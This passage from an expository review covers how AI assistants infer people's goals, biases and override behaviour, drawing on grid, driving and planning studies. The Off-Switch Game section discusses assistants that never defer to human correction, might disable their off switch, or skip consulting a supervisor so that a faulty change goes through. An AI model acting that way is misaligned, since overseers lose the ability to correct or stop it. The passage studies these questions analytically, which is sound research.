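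The argument has two weaknesses. Program length depends on the programming language, and a contrived language could give the sensible explanation a one-character name. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, but do not prove, that the sensible explanation is more complex than the empty ones. They point out that it would have to include details such as how much an irrelevant number changes what someone will pay, and why the effect is larger for chocolate than for wine. The argument about the reversed explanation does not depend on this conjecture, and adopting that explanation would do the most harm, since the assistant would try to keep the phone away from its owner.

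Evidence about how someone reached a decision can sometimes help show what they wanted. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player who calls with a hand that loses only if her opponent, who has been playing very confidently, holds two particular cards. She may want to win money and have judged from the odds that he is unlikely to have them, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and have judged from his confidence that he does. The call fits both goals, even though they are opposites. Her reasoning would reveal which goal she had, provided the observer could tell which of her thoughts were about the cards and which were about her opponent.

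People work out each other's goals all the time, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that they can do so only because they share "normative assumptions", beliefs about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. Observation alone cannot supply these assumptions. Computational rationality is one of them. It holds that people do the best they can within their limits, so it rules out, before any behavior is observed, the possibility that someone is consistently bad at avoiding the phone.

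### Assumptions that restore an answer

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested how much an observer must assume to work out a person's biases and goals. They first assume that a person plans the same way in similar tasks, so an explanation of the person's behavior in one task must also fit the others. This is not enough, because a person could consistently pursue the opposite of what they want. The observer must also either assume that the person plans close to optimally or know what the person wants in some of the tasks.

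Each option led to an algorithm in which a neural network learns to imitate the person's planning. If some goals are known, the network trains on those tasks first and then infers the goals in the rest. If none are known, it first learns to imitate a simulated optimal planner, then adjusts its planning and its estimates of the goals together.

Shah and colleagues tried both on simulated people moving around a grid in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. One planned optimally, and five had biases such as short-sightedness, hyperbolic discounting or overconfidence. Each of the six also had a noisy version. The score was the reward an optimal planner would earn by relying on the inferred goals, as a percentage of the maximum possible.

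| What the observer assumed | Average score |
|---|---|
| Same planning throughout, some goals known | 89.5% |
| Same planning throughout, person close to optimal | about 86% |
| Person follows the Boltzmann rule | 79.7% |
| Person is optimal | 67.0% |
| Same planning throughout, nothing else | near zero |

Learning how someone plans therefore worked better than making a wrong assumption about it, but the neural network was an imprecise planner. When the simulated person was optimal, an exact model of optimal planning scored 98.1%, while the learned planners scored around 87%. The exact model did well only when its assumption about the person was nearly right, and its score fell to 8.7% when the person made Boltzmann errors.

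These assumptions have drawbacks. Assuming that a person plans the same way in every task may be wrong, because people often have rules of thumb for particular tasks. Assuming that someone is close to optimal is safest for people who know a task well. For example, Rawat and Rust describe how Google Maps used 110 million trips to infer how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, which improved its recommended routes by 16–24%. The same assumption is least safe for people who badly need help. If goals are assumed to be known, they have to come from somewhere other than the behaviour in question, such as an experimenter who sets the task, as in the Lunar Lander study by Reddy and colleagues.

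### Inferring how fast someone forgets

When an assistant knows a person's goal, it can focus on inferring their limits. *More Than Irrational*, by Zhu and colleagues, does this using its model of a person who reasons correctly from a corrupted memory. The assistant sees what the person sees and does, and has to infer how quickly they forget and what they currently remember.

The test was a T-maze, a classic working-memory task. The person starts in a corridor and can see only the adjacent squares. A room at the bottom contains an object, such as a ball, and the same object marks one of two arms at the top. Reaching the matching arm earns a reward that shrinks with the time taken, and the wrong arm earns nothing. At each step, each stored sighting of the object disappears with probability θ, the decay rate. A sighting survives three steps with probability 0.6³, or 0.22, when θ is 0.4, but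 only 0.3³, or 0.03, when θ is 0.7.

Zhu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to find a good policy for each decay rate, so the simulated people plan around their own forgetfulness.

| Decay rate | What the simulated person does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Takes one step down, sees the object and goes straight to the matching arm |
| 0.4 | Looks at the object several times before setting off |
| 0.7 | Forgets the object before the turn and goes back to check |
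| 1 | Doesn't look at all, and guesses |

A person who would forget an object at once has no reason to look at it before guessing, since looking would only waste time. An observer who assumed the person had a good memory might mistakenly think they guessed because they didn't care about the reward.

Inferring the decay rate is difficult because a person can lose an old memory at any moment, which changes everything they had concluded from it. The assistant therefore can't update its estimate of the person's belief one step at a time. It has to work from the whole remembered record, and the number of possible records soon becomes too large to list. Zhu and colleagues used a nested particle filter, which replaces the full list with a sample. Each "particle" is a guess with a weight attached. Outer particles are guesses about the decay rate, and each one has its own set of inner particles, which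 are guesses about what a person with that rate now remembers. After each action, the filter does the following:

1. For each inner particle, it adds what the person has just seen and simulates one step of forgetting at that decay rate.
2. It applies Bayes' rule to the resulting record to find what the person would believe.
3. It calculates how likely someone with that belief and that decay rate would be to take the action the assistant observed.
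4. It multiplies the inner particle's weight by that likelihood.
5. It multiplies the weight of each decay rate by the average likelihood across its inner particles, then rescales the weights so that they add up to one.

Suppose a person who has seen the ball turns back towards the room. At a decay rate of 0, every inner particle still contains the ball, and turning back has a probability of perhaps 0.05. At a rate of 0.7, suppose that six of ten equally weighted inner particles have lost the ball, and that turning back has a probability of 0.9 in those six and 0.05 in the other four. Its overall probability is then 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.56. Turning back therefore multiplies the odds of a rate of 0.7 over a rate of 0 by about 11. If the rate is 0.7, turning back also raises the probability that the person has forgotten the ball from 0.6 to 0.54/0.56, or about 0.96.

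In the experiment, the assistant's average estimate of the decay rate was off by 0.0087 after 100 steps. The error had fallen by 90% after 45 steps and by 95% after 78. When the true rate was 0.4, the filter took a while to distinguish it from 0.6 because the two rates produce similar behaviour.

Much of this accuracy comes from the design of the test. The true rate was always one of eleven values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and the assistant's prior covered exactly those eleven. Leaving about 9% of the probability on a neighbouring value would produce the average error of 0.0087. The assistant also knew how the maze worked, how memories decay and which policy went with each rate. The simulation was well-specified, meaning that the simulated person followed the assistant's user model exactly. It showed that the behaviour contained enough information to identify the rate and that the filter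 could extract it. Real people forget in more complicated ways, and Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their memory model is probably too simple for them.

They then let an assistant act on its estimates. It knew which arm was correct and could stay silent, remind the person of something they had seen, or tell them which way to go. A reminder had a small cost and a direction had a larger one. The assistant learned by reinforcement learning to suit its help to the person:

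- With decay rates up to 0.3, it rarely intervened.
- Between 0.4 and 0.8, it gave many more reminders and directions, with the reminders often coming just before the turn.
- At 0.9 and above, it relied more on directions, because the person would probably forget a reminder at once. At a rate of 1, it gave a direction only at the last step.

The simulated people were easy to help because they always believed a reminder and followed a direction whenever they were unsure enough. Zhu and colleagues reported which kinds of help the assistant chose, but did not compare its results with those of an assistant that ignored memory. The demonstration therefore shows that an estimate of someone's memory can change which help is best, but not how much the person gains when the assistant uses that estimate.

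### When mistakes are informative

A person's mistakes can make their goals easier to infer. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated drivers who cared about speed to different degrees. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged into the next lane however much they cared about speed, so watching them revealed almost nothing about their preferences. A driver who planned only three steps ahead merged if they cared little about speed, but swerved off the road to overtake if they cared a lot. Watching this short-sighted driver gave an observer about as much information as ruling out two of the four possible sets of preferences.

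Noise can help in a similar way. If the programmer from the earlier examples always chose the refactor over the patch, an observer would learn only that they prefer it. Under the Boltzmann rule with k = 0.2, they choose it 73% of the time, and an observer who knows k can calculate that the refactor is worth about 5 more than the patch (ln(0.73/0.27)/0.2). Chan and colleagues proved that in some tasks an observer learns nothing from a rational person's behaviour about which of many reward functions they have, but can identify the reward function completely if the person follows a Boltzmann policy.

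Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, found a related difference in what an observer can learn about people who are still discovering what they like, such as someone trying out film genres. If the observer knows only that the person's choices improve, with their average loss per choice shrinking towards zero, it can learn which option is best but may never learn how much the person values the others. If the person's choices settle into a Boltzmann pattern with a known k, the observer can also recover those values, up to a constant, from how often the person chooses each option.

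These benefits depend on the observer having the right user model. If the programmer's observer assumed k = 1 instead of 0.2, it would estimate the difference in value as 1 instead of 5.

### When the user model is wrong

In the search for the phone, an assistant that wrongly assumed the person had a good memory lowered the probability of the truth from its prior of 0.5 to 0.1 after the person opened the bag, so watching made its estimate worse. Chan and colleagues found in simulations that an observer's conclusions could also be worse than its prior when it used the Boltzmann rule to interpret people with systematic biases. For example, a short-sighted person takes a small reward nearby because they can't see a larger one further away, and the observer concludes that the two are worth nearly the same to them.

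The user model did not have to be perfect. In many cases, an observer given the type of bias but not its strength did much better than one that used the Boltzmann rule, which treats mistakes as noise. Even confusing two forms of short-sightedness, a limited planning horizon and steep discounting, was better than using that rule.

Mistaking one bias for another could be more serious when the two are less alike. Shah and colleagues describe a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and finishes late. The student underestimated the work. But an assistant that attributed the delay to hyperbolic discounting might conclude that the student enjoys writing through the night, and delete the draft so that they could enjoy writing it again.

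Researchers disagree about how much damage small errors in a user model do. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved results on both sides. In any task with continuous actions, a person can differ very slightly from the user model and still lead the observer to a badly wrong reward function. But this result relies on a contrived person who deviates at exactly the actions the observer happens to see. Under a smoothness condition, the expected squared error in the inferred reward parameters is at most

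(2/c) × the average KL divergence of the person's policy from the user model,

where the constant c measures how sharply the actions distinguish one reward function from another. Roughly, the condition requires that as someone comes to like chocolate more, they never switch from chocolate to vanilla. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation task that breaks it.

The guarantee can also be very loose. For a person who discounts at 0.95 per step and a user model that assumes 0.99, with four actions and rewards between −1 and 1, the formula gives an upper bound of 640 on the KL divergence, which is too large to be useful.

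Their experiments were more encouraging. Ten people played Lunar Lander, often crashing because they didn't allow for gravity, and the researchers trained a program to imitate them. An observer then inferred the position of the landing pad from the program's flights. The observer's estimates improved steadily as the researchers gradually shifted its user model from a near-optimal pilot towards the imitation. This was a favourable test, because every change moved the user model directly towards the truth. A researcher who adds a plausible bias to a user model can't be sure that the change will bring it closer to the truth.

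Skalse and Abate (2024) were more pessimistic in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. They worked out exactly how far behaviour can depart from a user model before the error in the inferred reward function passes a given threshold, and concluded that very mild departures can cause very large errors. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that no realistic model of behaviour will ever be entirely free of such departures. The practical question is whether people's actual errors resemble the contrived ones or the smooth ones, and a study of ten Lunar Lander players is too small to answer it. Hong and colleagues also assume that the correct user model would identify a single reward function, which sets aside the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann raised.

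### Testing the person instead of watching

Some biases cannot be detected from a person's actions alone. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, consider someone who repeatedly chooses among options and misjudges how their choices turn out. Suppose they mistake 40% of failures for successes. An option that works half the time then appears to work 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 70% of the time. Their choices follow the same pattern as those of an unbiased person whose options really are that reliable, so observers who see only the choices cannot tell the two people apart, however long they watch. In simulations, classifiers given this task were right half the time, the same as guessing.

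An observer who could also see the true outcomes did learn to distinguish them. A coding assistant that sees whether the tests pass is therefore in a better position than one that sees only which tool the programmer picks.

The more a person with confirmation bias expects an option to work, the less likely they are to register its failures. Biechy and colleagues proved that an observer can detect this bias by interfering, though whether it can do so from choices alone is an open question. If the observer makes an option fail repeatedly, an unbiased person gives up on it while a strongly biased one keeps choosing it. In one simulation, where both kinds of people were equally common, an observer could tell them apart about 95% of the time after 16 forced failures in a row. A milder version, which interfered only when the person chose the option freely, took 27 rounds and put an unbiased person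 through about 10 failures.

The test does not work for every bias. For example, it gives no information about someone who overlooks a fixed share of their successes but always recognises a failure. Biechy and colleagues consider 16 failures in a row far too disruptive for real use, and say that fabricating outcomes should be strictly prohibited. An assistant can get evidence with less burden on the person by offering help that they are free to override or reject.

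## Assistants that act but can be overridden

A passenger who can take the wheel of a self-driving car gives the car evidence about themselves whether or not they take it. The car also has to plan for the passenger's response, because a manoeuvre does no good if the passenger cancels it.

### When the assistant already knows the person's mistake

*Multi-View Decision Processes* (Dimitrakakis, Parkes and colleagues, 2017) studies what it calls the helper-AI problem. The person and the assistant share a reward function, which the assistant knows, but they disagree about how likely each action is to lead to each result. The assistant has the correct probabilities and knows exactly what the person gets wrong. For instance, a driver may overestimate the chance of an accident in the faster lanes of a motorway and so want to drive more slowly than is best. The driver can take over from the car at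 any time, but doing so incurs an override cost.

The assistant commits to a policy for the whole journey, and the person sees this policy and responds in the way that looks best to them. This is called a Stackelberg game. The assistant looks for the policy that turns out best once the person has responded. If the driver would override the fastest lane, the car might do better to choose a middle lane that doesn't worry the driver enough to make taking over worthwhile.

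Knowing the person's mistake can never make the assistant's best result worse, because the assistant could still choose the policy it would have chosen without that knowledge. However, finding the best policy is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. This is partly because the person's current actions depend on what the assistant has committed to doing later. Dimitrakakis and colleagues used an approximate method that works backwards from the last step.

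They also proved a limit on how much an assistant can lose by assuming the person shares its view of the world. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the loss is at most 2γd/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor and d measures the largest disagreement about the effects of any action. With γ = 0.95, the limit is 760d. The total reward can't exceed 20, so the limit is informative only when d is below about 0.026.

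They simulated the motorway and a grid on which the person collects food and maintains a shelter. Assistants that knew the person's mistake did considerably better than the alternatives. When the penalty for overriding was small, an assistant that assumed the person was already right did worse than leaving the mistaken person in charge. The person kept overriding it, so they followed their own plan anyway and incurred the penalty each time.

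Results improved as the override cost rose, because the simulated person took over less often. Every takeover in these tests reflected a mistake by that person. If the person had sometimes been right, a higher cost would also have discouraged useful corrections.

### Allowing or overriding one action at a time

Dimitrakakis and colleagues left the problem of estimating the person's model to future work. Çelikok and colleagues took it up, treating both the person's model and their override cost as unknown. They also dropped the assumption that the person knows the assistant's entire policy, since a passenger can usually see only what the car is about to do. In their protocol, each step goes as follows:

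1. The assistant chooses an action, and the person sees it.
2. The person allows the action or replaces it with another, which costs them the override cost.
3. The resulting action takes effect, and both of them see what it was.

The designer can also penalize the assistant when the person overrides it. In a car, this discourages the assistant from forcing the passenger to take control. For an autopilot, the designer might instead reward the assistant for being overridden, so that it safely prompts a pilot whose attention is drifting to take over.

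Each side acts on its own subjective task model. An objective task model describes the task correctly and defines the best possible behaviour, but neither side nor the designer has to know it. The two subjective models can differ in what effects they assign to actions, as in the motorway example, or in how they value delayed rewards, as in the doughnut shop example.

The result of an assistant's action depends partly on the person. If the car tries to drive past the doughnut shop, it may end up beyond the shop or parked outside, depending on whether the passenger overrides it. Uncertainty about the passenger therefore works like uncertainty about the road, because both make the next state uncertain. Çelikok and colleagues add the person's unknown parameters and current beliefs to the hidden state, which turns the assistant's problem into a Bayes-adaptive POMDP.

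### When a person will override

To plan in this way, the assistant has to predict when the person will override it. The person's decision could depend on what they expect the assistant to do next, which could depend on what the assistant predicts the person will do, and so on. Çelikok and colleagues avoid this regress by assuming the person is optimistic and expects the assistant to agree with them from the next step on.

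Let c be the override cost, and let Q and V be values calculated from the person's own task model. If the person allows action a, they expect its immediate result followed by the course they would have chosen themselves, which is worth Q(a). If they replace it with action b, they expect Q(b) − c. As long as the cost doesn't change which replacement is best, they will choose their favourite action, whose Q-value is V, and expect V − c. They therefore override exactly when V − c is greater than Q(a), or

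V − Q(a) > c.

In other words, the person overrides when the assistant's action looks worse than their own choice by more than the cost of replacing it.

In the earlier example of hyperbolic discounting, when the car is outside the shop, stopping for a doughnut is worth 4 to the passenger and driving three more steps to the café is worth 2.5, so V − Q for driving on is 1.5. Six steps before the shop, the direct route to the café is worth 1 to them and a detour that takes two steps longer is worth 10/12, or 0.83, so V − Q for the detour is only 0.17.

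| Override cost | Car takes the detour | Car drives past the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.17 | Passenger overrides | Passenger overrides |
| Between 0.17 and 1.5 | Passenger allows it | Passenger overrides |
| Above 1.5 | Passenger allows it | Passenger allows it |

In the middle row, the detour gets the passenger to the café even though they see no need for it.

An optimistic person never overrides an assistant to teach it. Suppose a car makes a small mistake at every junction, each lowering the passenger's utility by 0.15, while an override lowers it by 0.2. The optimistic passenger lets every mistake pass. A passenger who expected ten more mistakes might override the first if that would teach the car to stop making them. An assistant that assumes the passenger is optimistic could therefore misread this lesson as a sign that the passenger cared more about the first mistake, or found overriding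 easier, than they did.

### Sorting people by their responses

A person's discount parameter or override cost can take infinitely many values, but on a grid with finitely many squares and actions, there are only finitely many ways to respond to the assistant's choices. People with different parameters who would respond in the same way form a behavioural class, and the assistant can treat them alike.

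Çelikok and colleagues represent the possibilities with particles, each pairing a candidate task model with an override cost. For each particle, they work out in advance how a person with that model and cost would respond. When the real person responds, the assistant keeps the particles that match the response and discards the rest.

Suppose a car starts with six candidate passengers. Three discount the future gently, with g = 0.1 in the hyperbolic formula, and three discount it steeply, with g = 1. Within each group, one candidate has an override cost of 0.1, one of 0.6 and one of 2. The three patient candidates would let the car drive past the doughnut shop, because the meal is still worth 7.7 to them there, and so would the impatient candidate with an override cost of 2. If the passenger takes the wheel outside the shop, the car can rule out these four. On the next trip it tries the detour.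 The remaining candidate with a cost of 0.1 would override it and the one with a cost of 0.6 would not, so the passenger's response shows which of the two is correct.

The assistant chooses its actions by Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates possible futures one at a time and spends more simulations on the branches that have gone well so far. For each simulation, the planner draws one candidate and keeps it fixed while trying a series of actions and predicting which ones a person who fits that candidate would override. The tree branches on the person's responses, which makes the planning Bayes-adaptive.

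Fixed responses let the assistant learn quickly, but a real passenger might knock the wheel by accident, and the assistant would then discard the correct candidate. Çelikok and colleagues suggest adding new candidates by slightly changing existing ones, and using a neural network to predict their responses quickly. They didn't need this in their experiments. Allowing every candidate a small chance of error, as the Boltzmann rule does, would also prevent one accident from ruling out the correct candidate.

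A simpler alternative is to count overrides without trying to explain them. *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) estimates the chance that an operator will step in from a running average of past interventions. If the old average carries 90% of the weight, one more override raises an estimate of 0.5 to 0.55. When the estimate is high, the system plans for an override, and when it is very low, the system stops relying on one and may alert the operator. But knowing how often a passenger has taken the wheel outside a doughnut shop is little help in predicting whether they would accept a detour they have never been offered. A model of their discounting can predict this.

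### The Food Truck experiment

Çelikok and colleagues tested their method on simulated passengers in Food Truck, a grid version of the doughnut problem. The routes include the shortest one to the vegan restaurant, one that ends at the doughnut shop, and a detour. The car had to learn how steeply the passenger discounted delayed rewards and how large a penalty they incurred by taking over. It started with 2,000 candidate pairs, which combined each of 400 discount parameters with each of five override penalties.

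Passengers with a discount parameter of 0.5 or less agreed with the car and let it take the blue route. For those with a parameter of 2 or more, the outcome depended on the override cost.

| Override cost | How the impatient passenger responds | What the car learns to do |
|---|---|---|
| Low (up to 0.2) | Overrides whenever they disagree | Take the red route, since nothing else is possible |
| Medium (0.21 to 0.4) | Overrides the blue route but allows the purple one | Take the purple route |
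| High (0.4 or more) | Allows the blue route | Take the blue route |

When the override cost was medium, the car tried the blue route in the first episodes and the passenger overrode it. The car then switched to the purple route, which greatly increased the total reward. The reported example used a discount parameter of 7.5 and an override cost of 0.21.

Modelling the passenger made this difference only in the middle range of override costs. With a high cost, the passenger would have reached the restaurant even if the car's model had left out temptation, and with a low cost, the passenger ate a doughnut however accurate the model was. The method's benefit therefore depends on how often real override costs fall within such a range, which a simulation can't show.

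The car also knew from the start that the vegan restaurant was the best destination, so it never had to decide whether an override meant that the passenger really preferred doughnuts. The experimenters scored each trip by the undiscounted sum of its rewards, which treats the passenger's impatience outside the shop as a mistake. The experiment doesn't address whether it is ethical for an assistant to steer someone on that basis.

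### The Food Shelter experiment

The second experiment used the food-and-shelter grid from Dimitrakakis and colleagues. Food appeared at random and gave a reward of 1. The shelter collapsed with probability 0.1 at each step, and each step without shelter reduced the reward by 0.1. The simulated person had the mistaken beliefs described earlier, with ε at 0.45, and so thought that diagonal moves never succeed. Çelikok and colleagues chose this value because it had produced the person's worst performance in the earlier study.

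Each override cost the person 0.05 and the assistant 0.2. The assistant considered 1,200 combinations of error (0 to 0.45) and override cost (0 to 0.5). Over 19 runs of 100 steps each, it typically identified the person's model within about 10 steps. It consistently earned more than the person did alone, and more than an assistant that ignored the person's likely responses.

The gain came from situations in which the person allowed a diagonal move. Under the override rule, they allowed one only when they expected to lose no more than 0.05 from it. When they expected to lose more, they overrode the assistant even though it was right.

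Çelikok and colleagues then reversed the roles, so that the person knew the true probabilities and the assistant overestimated the failures. An assistant that ignored the person did very badly, because the person kept overriding it and each override carried a penalty of 0.2. The assistant that modelled the person soon learned to behave much as the person would have, by predicting which actions the person would override and avoiding them, without correcting its own view of how moves work. The penalty gives the assistant a reason to follow someone who is mistaken according to its own model.

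When the person and the assistant both had the correct model, an assistant that ignored the person still did slightly worse than one that modelled them. The tree search was only approximate, and knowing what the person would override helped the second assistant avoid some planning errors.

These results show that overrides can help or hinder people. In *Artificial intelligence can offset human frailties, leading to better decisions*, an article from the Finnish research institute HIIT, Çelikok describes chess teams that pair a human with a program. Çelikok says novices make better partners than grandmasters, who lose by overriding the program. The article gives no figures to support this, and the claim would hold only where the program makes better decisions than the human.

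Both experiments used only simulated people. These simulated people followed the optimistic override rule exactly, their true parameters lay within the range the assistant considered, and the assistant knew the reward function. The experiments show that the method works under those conditions.

### How far to defer to a person who errs

An assistant that is certain what the person wants has little reason to accept a correction it thinks is wrong. In Çelikok and colleagues' experiments, the assistant gives way because the protocol lets the person override it and because overrides carry a penalty. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines whether uncertainty about what the person wants could give an assistant its own reason to defer.

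In their game, the assistant is considering an action with an unknown value U to the person. It can act immediately, switch itself off for a value of 0, or announce the action and wait. If it waits, the person either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

Suppose the assistant thinks U is 10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting immediately has an expected value of 2. If the person always judges correctly, waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, because they will stop the action whenever it is bad. If they judge correctly with probability q, waiting is worth 6q − 4(1 − q), or 10q − 4, which is greater than 2 only when q is above 0.6. So the assistant should wait if the person is more likely to be right than its own best guess. If it were 95% sure the action was good, the person would have to be right more than 95% of the time.

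Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that waiting for a perfectly rational person is never worse than the alternatives, and that an assistant certain of U should wait only for such a person. In their example, a toddler rides alone to preschool in a self-driving car. The car is certain of its task and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving, so it would be irresponsible to show the toddler an off switch.

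They also derived a formula for cases in between. If the assistant's belief about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting over its best alternative is

Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × P(correction).

Here π is the probability that the person lets the action go ahead, and E[π′] is how much that probability rises, on average, as the action becomes more valuable. A correction is a decision against the assistant's best guess. The first term is large when the assistant is unsure and the person responds strongly to what is at stake. The second term is the value that corrections would lose if they were unrelated to the action's value. If a passenger took the wheel outside a doughnut shop no matter how good the meal ahead was, the first term would be zero, and the assistant would gain nothing by waiting for their decision.

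A designer could make an assistant defer more by making it less certain than the evidence justifies, but in simulations the assistant was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to wait but less able to pick a good action, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from. The game also covers only one decision, in which the assistant can learn only from the person's choice. An assistant with another source of information might disable the off switch, learn what it needs to know, and then decide for itself.

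Later work modelled the person's errors differently. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) recast the problem as a game of incomplete information. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) object that the 2017 paper unrealistically assumes an irrational person tries to minimise their own utility. They instead model a boundedly rational person who has trouble telling similar options apart. The person first reveals some preferences, and the assistant uses these to estimate their utility function before deciding whether to defer.

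They reached much the same conclusion as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. If the person is boundedly rational, an assistant that has no uncertainty about their utility should never defer to them. In 1,000 simulations, each with 30 noisy preferences, an assistant that treated its best estimate as exact never deferred, while three versions that kept track of their uncertainty sometimes did. The set-up guarantees the first result, because an assistant that treats its estimate as exact allows for the person's errors but not for useful corrections. A system trained to output a single best estimate of what someone wants may therefore avoid that person's supervision even when the estimate is poor.

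Adding a penalty for each message makes this worse. An assistant without uncertainty then never defers, even to a perfectly rational person, because it expects to learn nothing that would offset the penalty. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that people who value their supervisory role shouldn't penalise the assistant for consulting them.

Some people seem to make errors only because an assistant forces them to choose. Suppose a programmer rates a patch 8 for speed and 4 for readability, and a refactor 4 for speed and 8 for readability. They may have no settled view about which quality matters more. If they must choose, they will pick the patch when speed matters more to them, but may pick the refactor the next day. An assistant that assumes they have a single utility function will treat these changes as errors, and may therefore trust their judgement less.

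Benavoli and colleagues propose letting the person say that two options are incomparable, and representing the person's preferences with several utility functions. They proved that, if the person is rational, deferring is then never dominated, meaning that no alternative is better by their standard for comparing several utilities. This does not prove that the assistant will defer, because the alternatives may be undominated too. Deferring is still dominated if the person is boundedly rational and the assistant has no uncertainty.

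They propose that obeying shutdown commands take strict priority over every other task, so the assistant would not consider whether the person was competent to give the command. They argue that this is workable because "shut down" is a fairly clear instruction and engineers can prepare for its consequences, for example by having a qualified pilot ready when an autopilot switches off. Giving the same priority to a vague instruction, such as avoiding harm, would be much harder.

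Deferring also does little good if the person lacks the information to judge. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) describes a chief executive without technical training who supervises a coding assistant. The assistant proposes to refactor the login system and discovers a hidden fault that the change would expose. A sound refactor is worth 430 to the executive and a faulty one −840. The executive can't inspect the code and puts the probability of a fault at 0.3, so the refactor appears to be worth 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49, and they would approve it if asked. Asking carries a penalty of 100, so an assistant that predicts this answer goes ahead without asking, and the faulty change takes effect.

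The executive's decision is reasonable given what they know. The problem disappears if both sides understand that the assistant asks only when it has found a fault, because the executive then knows to stop the change whenever the assistant asks. Tong also shows how the executive could come to understand this over repeated rounds, by seeing the results of earlier changes or by learning what the assistant's questions mean. In the model, the assistant can only proceed or ask. A real coding assistant could also withdraw the proposal, or explain the fault so that the executive can make an informed decision.

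## Assistants that advise or propose

An assistant that only advises doesn't act on the task, so the person has nothing to override. This suits an assistant that is unsure of the person's goals and limits, because the person can ignore a bad suggestion, whereas a bad change to code or a route takes effect immediately.

This protection works only if the person is likely to reject bad advice, as De Peuter and Kaski point out, and some biases make people accept it. For example, a programmer who always overlooks a certain kind of bug will approve a patch that contains one. Telling the person how confident the assistant is may not solve the problem. In *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*, Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026) note that people often struggle to judge from stated confidence when to trust a prediction. They proved that learning when to trust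 predictions can be easier if an outcome never becomes less likely as the person and the AI both grow more confident of it.

### How a person takes advice

De Peuter and Kaski studied tasks that are new to the person, such as designing a house for a new client. The assistant has no past behaviour to learn from, and the person can't fully describe what they want. At each step the assistant suggests one action for the person to consider, then updates its beliefs based on what the person does next.

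Its user model has two stages:

1. The person picks an action of their own by the Boltzmann choice rule, with reliability k₁.
2. They compare it with the suggestion and switch with probability exp(k₂D)/(1 + exp(k₂D)), where D is how much better the suggestion looks to them.

In design tasks, they then compare the result with leaving the design as it is. All the values come from the person's subjective task model, so a mistaken belief affects both stages.

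With k₁ = 0.2 and no advice, the programmer who values a patch at 4 and a refactor at 9 chooses the refactor 73% of the time. If k₂ is higher, at 2, a programmer who had picked the patch almost always switches when the assistant suggests the refactor, but one who had picked the refactor almost never switches when it suggests the patch. The bad advice therefore leaves the chance of choosing the refactor at about 73%.

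If comparing were no easier than choosing, with k₂ also at 0.2, the good suggestion would raise the figure to 93% and the bad one would lower it to 53%. So whether bad advice does harm depends on how well people compare options. In one of their two experiments, De Peuter and Kaski set k₂ to ten times k₁, which built much of the protection against bad advice into the simulation. Even a high k₂ would not protect a programmer who wrongly believed the patch was worth 14, because they would compare the options carefully and still accept the worse one. Misunderstanding can also lead people to turn down good advice, as De Peuter and Kaski note from an earlier experiment with people.

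### Planning over many possible people

De Peuter and Kaski's assistant chooses its advice with a tree search like the one in Çelikok and colleagues' work. The person's goals are unknown, as are their limits, so the planner samples candidate people with particular goals and limits and scores each simulated future by the reward function of the candidate being simulated.

The search accounts for learning without calculating a new belief at every branch. If some people refuse to consider distant places, the branch in which the person accepts a distant museum will contain mostly simulated people without this bias, so the advice that scores best further along that branch will suit people without it. The method needs a lot of computation. In the first experiment, the planner ran 750,000 simulations for each decision, and a single simulated trip took about ten hours of processor time.

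### The day trip

In that experiment, a simulated person plans a day out by choosing from 100 places. Each place has a location, a visiting time, an admission price and topics from a list of 20. The trip's value rises with the time spent at places that interest the person and falls as the total admission price approaches their limit. A program always finds the shortest route between the chosen places, but the person judges by eye how adding a place would change the route. About half of the simulated people also have an anchoring bias and refuse to consider any place more than 500 metres from the current route.

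De Peuter and Kaski compared advice with three kinds of automation:

- One assistant watched the person plan alone for a while, inferred their goals and limits, and then took over.
- Another asked the person to compare pairs of trips, then took over.
- The last acted by default but handed control back for a step when it was too unsure.

Over 75 runs, from 18 interactions onward, people who received advice had significantly better trips than those with any of these alternatives. Advice started slowly because the trip began empty and the person had to add each place themselves. The anchoring bias also slowed progress. In a separate set of 50 runs where nobody had the bias, advice pulled ahead after 9 interactions.

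The advising assistant was only slightly better at inferring what people wanted. De Peuter and Kaski attribute more of its lead to people ignoring its bad suggestions, whereas an automated assistant's bad changes took effect. The assistants' candidate goals could not cover every possible set of interests, so all of them sometimes misjudged what the person wanted.

A hybrid assistant that could also edit the trip did better than the automated alternatives from 8 interactions onward. It added some places before making its first suggestion, which brought more of the map within 500 metres of the route, so the person refused fewer suggestions. This helps a person whose reluctance to add distant places is a bias, but if they simply wanted a compact trip, the assistant has already spread it out.

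### The inventory, and the cost of ignoring a bias

The second task is to manage stock for a business with three products. At each of 50 steps, the simulated person decides how much of each to make, up to 12 units in total. Unsold stock costs money to store, and running out loses future customers. The person knows the range of likely demand but can't plan for the whole range, so they use a single estimate, the average plus θ standard deviations. If θ is positive, they are optimistic and make too much; if it is negative, they are pessimistic.

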